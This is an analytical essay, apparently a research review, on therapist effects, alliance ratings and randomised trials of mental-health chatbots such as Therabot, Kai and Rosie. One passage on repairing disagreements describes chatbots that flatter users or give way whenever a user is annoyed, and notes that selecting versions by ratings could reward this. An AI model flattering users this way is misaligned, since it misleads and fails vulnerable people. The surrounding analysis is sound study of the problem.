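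That correlation comes from 24 therapists, and the true value could easily be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.7. The researchers left out a 25th therapist, whose clients made unusually slow progress. Most clients had also finished therapy before their therapist took the test, so success with clients might have improved the therapists' skills. An earlier experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe avoids this problem. The experimenters selected doctoral students with high or low scores, some from fields such as history and biology, and then had them see clients for seven sessions. The high scorers' clients did better at the end and three months later.

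The therapists at the counselling centre scored from 20 to 37 out of 50, so their clients saw therapists of very different skill. A developer could give an AI model a similar test, and the score would apply to everyone who uses that version.

### What one model's ratings can show

Suppose that one version of an AI model replaces all the therapists. The therapist's average rating is now the average for everybody, so the bracket that B multiplies is always zero and B drops out of the regression. The term u is the same for every user and merges with a. This leaves:

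Outcome = constant + W × (user's rating − average rating) + e

Users would still rate the model differently. In the Swedish study, only 7% of the variance in clients' ratings lay between therapists, and the other 93% would remain. The differences could come only from the users and their conversations. If only the between-therapist part predicts outcome, ratings of one model will not predict who benefits. With the W that Baldwin and colleagues estimated, a user whose rating is one standard deviation (26 points) above average would finish only 2 points better on the 180-point scale.

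The model's general ability to form alliances could still matter a great deal to all its users. Because they all have the same counsellor, researchers could detect this only by comparing them with another group, such as users of a different version of the model.

The session-level studies and the Swedish results lead to the rival prediction that W is not zero and that users who rate the model highly tend to benefit more. Some arithmetic supports this. The overall correlation between alliance and outcome is the sum of a part due to therapists and a part due to clients. The therapists' part cannot exceed the square root of the product of their shares of the variance in ratings and in outcomes. If those shares are 7% and 5%, the limit is √(0.07 × 0.05) = 0.06. Even if therapists accounted for 20% of the variance in ratings, the limit would be only 0.10. The overall correlation is 0.278, so most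 of it must come from differences among clients of the same therapist. B can still be larger than W, because it measures the effect per point and therapists' averages do not vary by many points.

Therapists differ very little in their results in internet therapy, yet Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome across 23 studies of it, almost the same as in face-to-face therapy. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes a study in which clients all used the same internet programme alongside their usual care. Those who rated the alliance higher after three weeks had larger reductions in symptoms.

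Users' ratings of their alliance with one model will therefore probably correlate modestly with outcome. If the correlation were 0.22, which is roughly what remains of 0.278 without the therapists' contribution, 57% of the users with above-median ratings would also have above-median improvement, compared with 43% of the other users. The ratings would be a poor guide to who needs help. Changes in one person's ratings may be more useful than their level, since a generous rater is likely to be generous every week.

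W could also be unusual for a particular model. Coyne and colleagues found that it varied from therapist to therapist. For therapists 1.5 standard deviations below the average it was negative, so their clients who rated the alliance higher improved less. Among thousands of therapists, those with a higher W would partly offset them. A version of an AI model has only one average W for its whole population of users, and we cannot infer it from research on human therapists.

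### Does a good alliance produce improvement?

A good alliance may help people get better, or people who are already getting better may think more highly of their therapist. Baldwin and colleagues argue that alliance ratings do more than record early improvement. If that were all they did, a given rating would predict the same outcome whichever therapist the client saw, and the association between alliance and outcome would be about the same within therapists (W) as between them (B). In their data the two were clearly different. But this argument relies on W being close to zero, and the reanalysis of the same sample found a significant association within therapists. The session-level evidence is stronger, because the alliance ratings came before the symptoms they predicted, but it supports both explanations.

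Adjusting statistically for early improvement can remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure, because the alliance in the first three sessions may have caused that improvement. The correlation in the internet programme study remained after such an adjustment.

*Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* notes that instrumental variable analyses have also confirmed the link between alliance and outcome. In these analyses, researchers look for something that affects the outcome only by changing the alliance, and use it as a substitute for random assignment. Anything that clearly meets this condition is hard to find in therapy, because whatever makes a therapist easier to work with probably helps clients in other ways too.

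Experiments that try to improve the alliance would be more convincing, but the few so far are not encouraging. Coyne and colleagues cite one study in which training therapists to form better alliances had no significant effect on clients' outcomes, and another in which some therapists became less effective after the training. The alliance probably has some causal effect, but the 8% figure likely exaggerates it. Developers can test this better than researchers who study human therapists, because they can randomly assign users to two versions of a model that differ only in how it discusses goals and tasks.

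### Can a machine be party to an alliance?

Researchers have given alliance questionnaires to chatbot users, sometimes changing little more than the word "therapist" to "app". It is disputed whether the scores mean the same thing as they do for human therapists.

Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, argue that when a therapist is warm and accepting, clients can conclude that another person has got to know them and thinks they are worth liking, which may change how they see themselves. Users who know that a chatbot's warmth comes from statistical training cannot draw that conclusion. Herbener and Damholdt call this missing part of the bond the genuineness gap. They also describe a credibility gap, in which people who doubt that a machine is qualified to help them expect less from it and follow its suggestions less closely.

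In *From Alliance to Nexus*, Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) object to using the word "alliance" for current chatbots. They argue that agreement on goals means something only if the other party could have disagreed, and that a chatbot that accepts whatever goal the user proposes is just mirroring it. They would reserve alliance questionnaires for systems that can challenge users, notice tension and renegotiate the plan, and they believe that no current system meets this standard.

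Two of the three components of the alliance concern practical cooperation. A user can judge whether a chatbot is working on the right problem in a sensible way without believing that it has feelings. Most of the research also relies on clients' ratings, which do not measure what the therapist feels, so a therapist who is privately bored may still be rated highly. Users' ratings of a chatbot might predict improvement as well as clients' ratings of therapists do, even if the relationship is of a different kind.

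The debate matters for the prediction about ratings because people differ in how much of a mind they attribute to a machine. Herbener and Damholdt cite research in which people who did not implicitly attribute consciousness to a chatbot found its support less helpful. When everyone uses the same model, such beliefs may explain a good part of the differences in ratings. A low score could then reflect a user's opinion of machines more than what happened in the conversation.

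### Repair after a disagreement

Even good alliances sometimes rupture, which means they deteriorate temporarily, for instance when a client resents a challenge or stops cooperating with a task. Cadena and colleagues point to a growing body of research in which acknowledging and resolving ruptures is associated with better outcomes.

Flückiger and colleagues give a mild example from the fifth session of a man's CBT for generalized anxiety disorder. The client calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff" and asks the therapist to just tell him what to do. The therapist asks what seems silly about it, without dropping the diary or giving him instructions. The therapist learns that the client was a "wild dog" before he married and settled down, is afraid to look honestly at that side of himself, and is unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. Agreeing that the diary was silly would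 have pleased the client, but the therapist would not have learned any of this.

Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, considers it an open question whether chatbots can form and resolve ruptures in the alliance. When a user gets annoyed, a model inclined to agree will tend to apologise and give way, which ends the friction without exploring its cause. Cadena and colleagues describe a comparison in which raters found a chatbot's replies more empathetic than those of human psychotherapists, but the psychotherapists asked more clarifying questions and were more likely to explore harmful patterns.

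Cadena and colleagues go too far in claiming that developers design chatbots to flatter. Excessive agreement is largely a side effect of training models on people's approval, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the problem much worse. A developer can also train a model to question a user's plan, hold its position and then discuss the disagreement. The harder problem, which Cadena and colleagues also raise, is whether users will put up with being challenged. An angry chatbot user can just close the window, whereas a client who leaves a session angry usually has another appointment and a therapist who will notice if they miss it.

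One reason not to train a model to maximise alliance ratings is that challenging a client may lower the rating at first and raise it only later, if repair of the alliance succeeds. A developer who chooses between versions by their average rating after each conversation could end up with one that never challenges clients.

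## What happens when every client has the same counsellor

A developer that releases one version of a model instead of another chooses the counsellor for everyone who uses it. The argument that this matters for public health runs as follows:

1. Some counsellors get better results than others.
2. One version of a model is, for practical purposes, one counsellor.
3. Everyone who uses that version therefore has the same counsellor.
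4. So if that counsellor is better or worse than average, the average outcome of all its users rises or falls by the full difference.

Decades of data on human therapists support the first premise. The second premise is an analogy, and it is the part of the argument most open to challenge. The last two steps depend on it, and the numbers are large if it holds.

### From one counsellor to ten million clients

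If outcomes are scaled so that their standard deviation across all clients is 1, an ICC of 5% means that the variance between therapists is 0.05 and their standard deviation is √0.05, or 0.22. When ten million clients see 10,000 therapists of randomly varying quality, with 1,000 clients each, the effects of good and bad therapists largely cancel out. Chance differences in which therapists the population gets will move its average outcome by only about 0.22 ÷ √10,000, or 0.002. If a single counsellor from the same pool sees all ten million clients, the figure is 0.22, a hundred times as large, because there are no other therapists to offset that counsellor's effect.

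Suppose that average care brings 50% of clients past some threshold, such as recovery. Outcomes among clients of the same counsellor have a standard deviation of √0.95, or 0.97. If the counsellor is one standard deviation below average, the typical client finishes 0.22 ÷ 0.97 = 0.23 of a standard deviation short of the threshold. In a normal distribution, 41% of clients would then get past it, or roughly 900,000 fewer people out of ten million. A counsellor one standard deviation above average would bring 59% past it, or 900,000 more. If the ten million clients were instead divided among 10,000 therapists, an equally unlucky draw would mean only about 9,000 fewer recoveries.

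These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the ICC. The table covers the range of ICCs that Saxon and Barkham found between the mildest and the most severe problems, and assumes a 50% recovery rate with average care throughout. In practice, severely distressed clients would recover less often.

| Therapist effect | Standard deviation between counsellors | Recovery rate with a counsellor one standard deviation below average | Fewer recoveries in ten million clients |
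|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 46% | 400,000 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 41% | 900,000 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 37% | 1.3 million |

Having one counsellor does not by itself make the expected outcome worse. About 16% of the 10,000 therapists are at least one standard deviation below average, so about 1.6 million of the ten million clients see one of them. If a single counsellor chosen at random sees every client, there is a 16% chance that all ten million have a counsellor at least that far below average. The expected number is 1.6 million either way, and a client who knows nothing about the counsellors has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

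A health service has reasons to prefer the 10,000 therapists, because clients who are doing badly can switch to another therapist and the service can find weak therapists by comparing them with the others.

### Variance is not the same as level

The therapist effect measures differences between therapists, so it is zero when every client has the same counsellor, even though that counsellor still influences every client's outcome. Similarly, if every home in a town gets the same dose of lead in its water, the lead may harm the whole town without explaining why one resident is sicker than another.

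In *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, James, Saxon and Barkham (2024) compare two imaginary services whose clients both improve by an average of 10 points. In one, all the therapists get similar results. In the other, some get much better results than others, so a client's prospects depend on which therapist is free. James and colleagues argue that services should aim for equity as well as a good average. A single AI model guarantees this kind of equity because every client has the same counsellor, but it would do so even if clients improved by an average of only three points.

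Outcomes can also improve while differences between therapists stay small. In 2016 Westra and colleagues compared ordinary CBT for worry with a version that added motivational interviewing, a way of drawing out a client's own reasons for change. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, therapists in the second group learned to switch to this approach whenever a client resisted. The two groups had similar results at the end of treatment, but worry fell more in the second group over the following year. Differences between therapists explained less than 1% of the variance. Teaching everyone the same response to resistance may have made the therapists better and more alike, although the trial did not test this directly.

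Measuring how effective a counsellor is requires a comparison, and fifteen randomised trials, with 910 participants in total, come close to providing one. In each trial, some people received a treatment from a therapist and others received the same treatment through self-help. The two groups had broadly equivalent outcomes and were equally likely to complete treatment, so therapists seemed to contribute very little overall.

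But researchers can only run such a trial with a treatment that works as a book or computer program, so the therapists were adding to something people could already use without them. The self-help could also include a little contact with a therapist. We can infer little from the result about treatments that consist entirely of conversation, which is what a general assistant offers.

Outcomes in these trials also varied about as much with self-help as with therapists. Differences between therapists should make outcomes vary more in the group that saw them, but a therapist effect of 5% would raise that group's standard deviation by only 2.6% (√(1 ÷ 0.95) = 1.026). With only 723 people completing treatment, the two standard deviations could easily differ by 10% through chance. The trials are therefore compatible with the usual estimate of 5%.

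### Losing the worst therapists and the best

A model of average quality would improve some clients' chances of recovery and reduce others'. In Saxon and Barkham's study, average therapists had a recovery rate of 60%, roughly midway between the rates of the best and worst groups. If every client had seen an average therapist, the recovery rate would have risen for clients of the worst therapists by about as much as it would have fallen for clients of the best.

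A model might also avoid some problems that make human therapists less effective. Saxon and Barkham found that clients did worse when their therapist's caseload included more people at risk of harming themselves or others, even after allowing for each client's own risk. A high-risk client whose therapist had few other such clients could expect a similar result to a typical client with a typical therapist. Taking caseload into account reduced the therapist effect from 7.8% to 6.6%, so caseload explained some of the differences between therapists. Saxon and Barkham speculate that the pressure of working with high-risk clients leads to burnout, whereas a model is not exhausted by one user's crisis when it talks to the next user.

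Health services can also raise average outcomes by removing weak therapists. *The Implications of Therapist Effects for Routine Practice, Policy, and Training* (Boswell, Kraus and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2015 simulation of this by Imel and colleagues. Replacing the worst-performing 5% of therapists with a random selection of better ones led thousands more simulated clients to respond to treatment over ten years.

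If a service dismissed the worst 5% of its therapists, its average therapist would be 0.11 therapist standard deviations better. With an ICC of 5%, one therapist standard deviation equals 0.22 outcome standard deviations, so the average outcome would improve by roughly 0.11 × 0.22 = 0.024 standard deviations. If half of the clients recovered before, about one percentage point more would do so now, or 100,000 people in ten million. This assumes the service can identify its worst therapists perfectly. In practice, it would dismiss some who had merely been unlucky with their clients.

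### Sending clients to the best therapists

A service could send more clients to its best therapists instead of removing its worst. In *Identifying Highly Effective Psychotherapists in a Managed Care Environment*, Brown, Lambert and colleagues (2005) examined how well this might work, using the records of 10,812 clients who had seen 281 therapists through an American insurer. They ranked the therapists by their results from 1999 to 2002, after adjusting for case mix, and checked how the top quarter did with new clients in 2003 and 2004.

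Earlier clients of the top quarter of therapists had improved by 5.9 points more than other therapists' clients on the study's symptom questionnaires. With new clients, the advantage was 2.8 points, less than half the apparent difference but still substantial. In raw scores, the top group's new clients improved 53% more than other therapists' new clients.

These clients were not randomly assigned to therapists, and some therapists may have submitted questionnaires mainly from clients who were doing well. The insurer also paid for the research, employed one of its authors and had paid two others as consultants. Still, the top group's continued advantage with new clients is good evidence that past results help predict future ones.

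The 71 therapists in the top group would have needed to see about four times as many clients to treat everyone in the study, which would be difficult in practice. A developer with an excellent model can reach more clients by running the same version on more machines. Because so many clients get the same version, choosing which one to release matters far more than choosing to hire one therapist.

### A developer can choose among candidates

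The population calculation treated the model as a random draw from the pool of human therapists. This shows how much depends on one counsellor, but developers do not have to choose a model at random. A model could also be better than any human therapist, or worse than anyone a health service would employ.

Suppose a developer builds ten candidate versions whose quality varies as much as that of human therapists. The best of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer could identify that version with certainty and released it, 64% of users would pass the threshold that 50% pass with average care.

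Real tests predict outcomes less reliably. When Anderson and colleagues gave human therapists a test of interpersonal skills, the therapists' scores correlated at 0.47 with their clients' improvement. A test that predicted a model's results equally well would reduce the expected advantage to 1.54 × 0.47 = 0.72 standard deviations, and 57% of users would pass the threshold. If the test measured something unrelated to outcomes, choosing the top scorer of ten candidates would be no better than choosing one at random. If it rewarded a harmful habit, such as agreeing with everything users say, the developer would tend to choose one of the worse candidates.

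Brown and colleagues also warn that the candidate that comes top in one test will usually score lower in the next, because luck helped it to win. A developer should therefore choose a version using one group of users or test cases and estimate its quality with another.

Testing can also show what needs to improve. Boswell and colleagues describe an inpatient programme for adolescents with substance abuse problems that compared its results with those of similar programmes and found it was doing poorly on violence and anger. Its therapists received training in that area, and violence outcomes improved. A developer can likewise respond to a weakness by retraining the model or changing its instructions. After checking that the change works, the developer can give the improved version to every user at once, while a health service would have to train thousands of therapists individually.

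### What a single model cannot offer

The counsellor with the best average results may not be the best for every client. Boswell and colleagues argue that therapists are often better described as well matched to certain problems than as better in general. If every client has the same counsellor, no client can be matched with someone better suited to their problems.

UMass Amherst describes a randomised trial in which Constantino and colleagues tested matching with 48 therapists and 218 outpatients at six community clinics in Cleveland, Ohio. They matched some clients with therapists whose past results showed that they treated those clients' problems well. The clinics assigned the other clients as usual. *Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual* (2021) reports that matched clients improved more, with effect sizes of 0.75 for weekly symptoms and everyday functioning,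 and 0.50 for general distress.

Even the smaller of these effects is more than twice the 0.22 that clients would gain from a counsellor one standard deviation above average. The two numbers come from different kinds of calculation, so the comparison is rough. The trial's estimates are also imprecise, and the confidence interval for general distress ran from almost no benefit to nearly twice the estimate. But if matching has even half the estimated effect, a service with thousands of ordinary therapists and a good referral system could do better than one fairly good model. A developer might recover some of the benefit of matching by offering several versions with different strengths, if it had the outcome data to decide who should use which.

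### Is a version really one counsellor?

One version of a model can be treated as a single counsellor even though its users have different experiences, because a human therapist's clients do too. A therapist effect exists when all the clients of one therapist share some advantage or disadvantage that other therapists' clients do not. For each source of variation in a model, we can therefore ask whether it affects a whole group of users together or each user separately.

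Because the model samples its replies randomly, the same message may get a perceptive reply on one occasion and a bland one on the next, much as a therapist has good and bad moments. This adds to the variation among a version's users, but the random choices are separate for each user, so their effect on the average of ten million people is negligible.

Differences that arise from stored memory belong with within-therapist variation, as do those that arise from preferences users set for themselves. An assistant that keeps notes from earlier chats may, after several months, respond very differently to two people who began with the same version. But human therapists also remember their clients and adapt to them, and a therapist who treats each of 50 clients differently is still one therapist. The version's general tendencies also continue to influence what the assistant records and how it uses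 the notes.

Whether system instructions create something like a difference between therapists depends on who writes them. Two companies might build counselling apps on the same underlying model, one with instructions to work through CBT exercises and the other with instructions mainly to listen. All of an app's users would share its instructions, so average results might differ between the two apps. That would resemble a difference between therapists, though the two apps would probably be more alike than two human therapists chosen at random.

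Everyone who uses the same release of the model has the same counsellor, and a new release is the closest equivalent of a different therapist. Clients in human therapy know when their therapist changes, but users of a model may not, because the developer can replace the release while they are still working on a problem and keep the same name and notes.

Several versions are usually in use at once, which gives the population some protection. If their quality varies independently, the standard deviation of the population's average is:

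standard deviation between counsellors × √(sum of the squared shares of clients)

For 10,000 therapists with equal caseloads, this gives the earlier figure of 0.002. For three versions with 50%, 30% and 20% of users, the square root is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, which gives 0.14. Bad luck of that size would mean about 550,000 fewer recoveries in ten million, compared with 900,000 for a single version. Having three versions is still much closer to having one counsellor than to having thousands. The versions are also unlikely to be fully independent, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods, so the true figure is probably between 0.14 and 0.22.

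With so few versions, researchers cannot estimate a therapist effect for AI models precisely. Wampold and Brown treated their 581 therapists as a random sample from a larger population, so they could draw conclusions about therapists they had not studied. A few commercial chatbots are not a random sample of all the models developers could build, so results for one version may not apply to other models, or even to its successor.

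A trial from the 1980s shows how easily researchers can mistake a counsellor's effect for a treatment's. Shapiro and Firth reported in 1987 that CBT was more effective for depression than psychodynamic interpersonal therapy. Two years later, as Saxon and Barkham recount, Shapiro and other colleagues traced the difference to one therapist, who had got relatively poor results with the psychodynamic therapy. They could do this because other therapists in the trial had used that therapy too. A trial of a single chatbot has only one counsellor, so a poor result might be due to chatbot therapy in general or just to that version.

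## What trials of single chatbots show

To find out how a chatbot would rank among human therapists, researchers would have to randomly assign similar clients either to the chatbot or to one of many therapists, and measure everyone's outcomes in the same way. Three recent randomised trials did not do this. They compared Therabot with a waiting list, Kai with group therapy and a waiting list, and Rosie, a chatbot for new parents, with a children's book club.

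### Therabot and the waiting list

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported on 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had marked symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half went on a waiting list. The other half got Therabot, a chatbot that prompted them daily for four weeks and remained available without prompts for four more.

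*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's review of the trial, reports that after four weeks PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. The gap of about 3.5 points is roughly 0.6 of the standard deviation of the changes. Effect sizes at that point were 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. After eight weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Only seven people withdrew.

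These results are good, but a waiting list is a weak comparator. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) leads with a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, but people on the waiting list improved more than half as much as those using Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compares the results to those of the best cognitive therapy. The trial can't support that comparison because it didn't assign anyone to a therapist. Participants also knew which group they were in, and about 27% were already having other treatment.

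Staff also read Therabot's replies after it had sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. At the same rate, 2.7 million equally troubled users would need about 380,000 safety interventions in eight weeks. The trial therefore measured the effect of Therabot under close supervision. The laboratory that built the chatbot also ran the trial.

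### Kai and group therapy

Kai is a commercial chatbot on WhatsApp and iMessage that combines open conversation with structured exercises, daily check-ins and a memory of earlier chats. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, 2026). Kai users finished about 2.2 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than either other group, and 2.0 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale than the waiting-list group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

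In a second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to describe the same trial with 977 students, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) report that average GAD-7 anxiety scores fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among Kai users and rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in both of the other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage was therefore due to other students getting worse. Shoshani has pointed out that the trial took place during a long period of national stress, so Kai may have done more to keep students' anxiety from rising than to relieve the anxiety they already had.

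Group therapy was a surprisingly weak comparison. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that 57.9% of Kai users who started with clinical anxiety dropped below the threshold, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 group sessions, so poor attendance does not explain the result. But each psychologist led about 20 people for 90 minutes, which leaves less than five minutes per student, while Kai users averaged 82 minutes a week of one-to-one conversation. The trial shows that Kai did better on anxiety than this group programme, which did no better than a waiting list. It provides very little evidence about how Kai would compare with individual therapists.

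Students in the same therapy group also shared a psychologist, so their outcomes were probably not independent. The second paper's analysis did not allow for this. If differences between groups of 20 accounted for 5% of the variance, the 331 students in group therapy would provide about as much information as 170 independent clients. The confidence interval for Kai's advantage should therefore be somewhat wider, but the anxiety result would still hold.

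Kai also had human back-up. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that its software had flagged and could contact the student, and a release on EurekAlert! describes a support team available around the clock. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) notes that Shoshani is the chief psychologist of Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot. An independent assistant randomised the students, and the analysts did not know which group was which. This limits bias in the analysis but not in the students' own ratings, which were used to measure every outcome.

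By week 12, 61% of Kai users were still active. About 35% of each group did not complete the follow-up three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, so the lasting benefits are less certain than the immediate ones. Dolan also reports that Kai users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. That could reflect recovery, or it could delay care for students Kai had not helped.

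### Rosie and people with few symptoms

*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the results of the Rosie chatbot trial, which Norell and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open*. The 400 participants were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and belonged to racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States. Half could use Rosie for a year and earned 50 cents per question, up to $45. The others joined a book club that sent them a children's book each month and let them contact the study's staff.

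After 12 months, Rosie users scored 0.1 points higher than the book club group on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale, and 0.2 points lower on the PHQ-9, a depression scale. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval for depression ran from a benefit of 1.05 points to a harm of 0.59, which rules out a large average effect on depression among these participants.

But most of these people started with few symptoms to recover from. Their median scores were 2 on the GAD-7 and 3 on the PHQ-9, far below the NHS thresholds for a clinical case. The trial could have shown that Rosie prevented new problems, but it did not. It provides almost no evidence of how Rosie would affect a parent who is already depressed.

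Rosie is also a different sort of chatbot, an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, according to *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, which reports an earlier pilot. When the app detected a possible emergency, a clinical social worker contacted the user within 24 hours. Maryland Today reports that the University of Maryland team that developed Rosie also planned its clinical trials. Attrition seems to have been low, at least in the chatbot group. Gallagher reports that 187 people, or 98.4% of that group, asked at least one question, which implies a group of 190. About 200 people would have been assigned to it.

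### Placing a chatbot among therapists

These results can be compared only roughly with those of human therapists in routine care. In the NHS service that Saxon and colleagues studied, clients of the average therapist improved by 7.8 points on the PHQ-9, and the standard deviation between therapists was 1.45 points. Therabot users improved by 7.9 points after eight weeks, which would make Therabot an almost average therapist. Kai users improved by only 0.9 points, which would put Kai nearly five standard deviations below average, worse than any therapist in the service could plausibly be.

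The comparison is meaningless because the students who used Kai and the NHS clients started with different levels of depression. The students' average PHQ-9 score was 7.6 at the start, so even if every student had been completely cured, Kai would have ranked slightly below the average NHS therapist. We also don't know how much the NHS clients would have improved without therapy.

A fair comparator would solve that problem, but the trial would also have to be large. Even if all 210 participants in the Therabot trial contributed PHQ-9 scores, the 95% interval for the four-week difference between groups runs from about 1.9 to 5.1 points, which is more than two therapist standard deviations wide. If the comparator had been a typical group of therapists instead of a waiting list, a trial of this size could have distinguished an excellent chatbot from a terrible one, but not a good one from an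 average one.

### Alliance ratings

Therabot's users rated it on the Working Alliance Inventory. The mean was 3.59, which Heinz and his colleagues considered similar to ratings in outpatient psychotherapy. Other chatbots have scored about the same. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, puts the average for chatbots at around 3.36 out of 5 on the short form of the questionnaire. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports that users of Wysa, an older chatbot, gave it 3.64 within five days of installing it. We are unlikely to learn which chatbot is the better counsellor from ratings this similar, given by such different users.

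Therabot's ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27, although everybody was rating the same chatbot.

Kai's users rated it about as warm and competent as students in group therapy rated their psychologists. Shoshani and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once, to test whether these perceptions were associated with better results. Students who perceived a stronger alliance used Kai more (standardised coefficient of 0.31) and improved more (0.58 in absolute value).

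Research on human therapists suggested that users' ratings of a single model would probably predict who benefits, with a correlation of about 0.22, but it left some doubt. In the Kai trial, ratings and improvement were associated even though all the users had the same counsellor.

The association is much stronger than predicted, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The coefficient comes from a structural equation model and is not a simple correlation. Such models often correct for measurement error, which makes relationships look stronger. The same students rated both Kai and their own symptoms, so any who tended to answer positively would have raised the coefficient.

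The association also does not prove that the alliance produced the improvement. The researchers randomly assigned students to Kai, but not to a stronger or weaker alliance with it, so students who were feeling better for other reasons may have credited Kai.

Findings about engagement show how misleading such associations can be. Kai users who sent more messages had larger reductions in anxiety, but in the Rosie trial, people who used the chatbot more had GAD-7 scores 1.6 points higher than those who used it less. Anxious parents may have had more questions, while students who found Kai helpful may have kept using it. This is more likely than the other possible explanation, that talking to Kai calms people and asking Rosie questions worries them.

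### This chatbot or chatbots in general

Each of these trials tested one chatbot, so its results may not apply to others. Psychotherapy researchers have long disagreed about how to handle the same problem with human therapists. Some treat therapists as *fixed effects* and draw conclusions only about the therapists in the trial. Others want to know how the treatment would work with other therapists, so they treat those in the trial as *random effects*, a sample from a larger population.

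The choice changes how certain the result is. The uncertainty in a group's average outcome, expressed as a variance, is:

Fixed: variance among clients of the same counsellor ÷ number of clients

Random: (variance between counsellors ÷ number of counsellors) + (variance among clients of the same counsellor ÷ number of clients)

Suppose a trial finds that chatbot users do better than people on a waiting list by 0.6 standard deviations. Suppose also that chatbots differ from one another as much as human therapists do, with an ICC of 5%. The table gives the approximate 95% interval under each approach.

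| Trial | Effect of the chatbots tested (fixed) | Effect of chatbots in general (random) |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot, 100 people per group | 0.33 to 0.87 | 0.09 to 1.11 |
| One chatbot, 10,000 people per group | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.16 to 1.04 |
| 20 chatbots with 500 users each, 10,000 people waiting | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

With 10,000 users, the researchers would know their own chatbot's effect very precisely, but they would learn little more about chatbots in general than with 100 users. To learn more, they would need to test more chatbots, which would also let them estimate how much chatbots differ. A trial of one chatbot cannot provide that estimate, so the 5% in this example comes from research on human therapists.

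Supporters of random effects argue that a treatment is little use if it works only with the therapists who happened to be in the trial. Ignoring differences between therapists also makes it easy to credit a treatment for the skill of a few therapists, or blame it for the weakness of one, as happened in the trial by Shapiro and Firth. Supporters of fixed effects reply that researchers rarely choose therapists at random. They pick therapists who are available, trained in the method and often enthusiastic about it, and it is unclear what larger population they represent. With only a handful of therapists, the estimate of how much they differ is also too poor to be much use.

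The case for fixed effects is stronger for chatbots than for people. The 60 therapists in a trial are too few to treat a whole country, so a health service has to generalise from them to other therapists. A single version of a chatbot can treat that many people, so a result that applies only to the version tested may be all a health service needs. That version is also not a random sample from any larger population of chatbots.

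This works only while the version stays the same. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that American drug regulators are used to products that are "fixed in time", whereas tools like Therabot are built to keep changing. Every change makes a version that the trial did not test. Some changes will be trivial, but the trial cannot show which ones. Therabot was still available only in research studies in August 2026, so the public could not use the tested version.

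The result also applies only to clients like those who took part. The Kai trial excluded students who were acutely suicidal, psychotic, in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa with patients from an NHS waiting list, but only 76 of the 2,161 patients screened entered the trial, and 30 of those dropped out. Depression changed by almost the same amount with and without Wysa. With so few people left, the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit, and the patients who stayed may have been quite unlike those who never joined.

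### What combining the trials adds

In the 2025 meta-analysis *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues combined 14 randomised trials, which covered more than one chatbot and had 6,314 participants in total. The average effect on problems such as depression and anxiety was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval was far wider, from −0.85 to 1.67.

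The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average effect, which is probably above zero. The prediction interval estimates the range in which the true effect would fall in a new trial of a similar kind. That range runs from serious harm to a larger benefit than almost any known psychological treatment provides. The prediction interval matters more to anyone about to release a new chatbot, because that chatbot could be much better or worse than the average.

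Some of the spread may come from differences between chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found larger effects for chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support than for those that helped with specific tasks. This finding is tentative because 14 trials are few for such a comparison and the two kinds of chatbot had different users.

Differences between human therapists give a rough idea of how much differences between chatbots might contribute to the spread in trial results. A prediction interval that wide implies that true effects vary across trials with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, or a variance of about 0.32. These figures are approximate because the interval should be centred on the average of 0.30 but isn't. With an ICC of 5%, the variance between human therapists is 0.05. If chatbots differed from one another as much as therapists do, that would account for only about 15%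 of the spread. Either chatbots vary far more than therapists, which is possible, or most of the spread has other causes.

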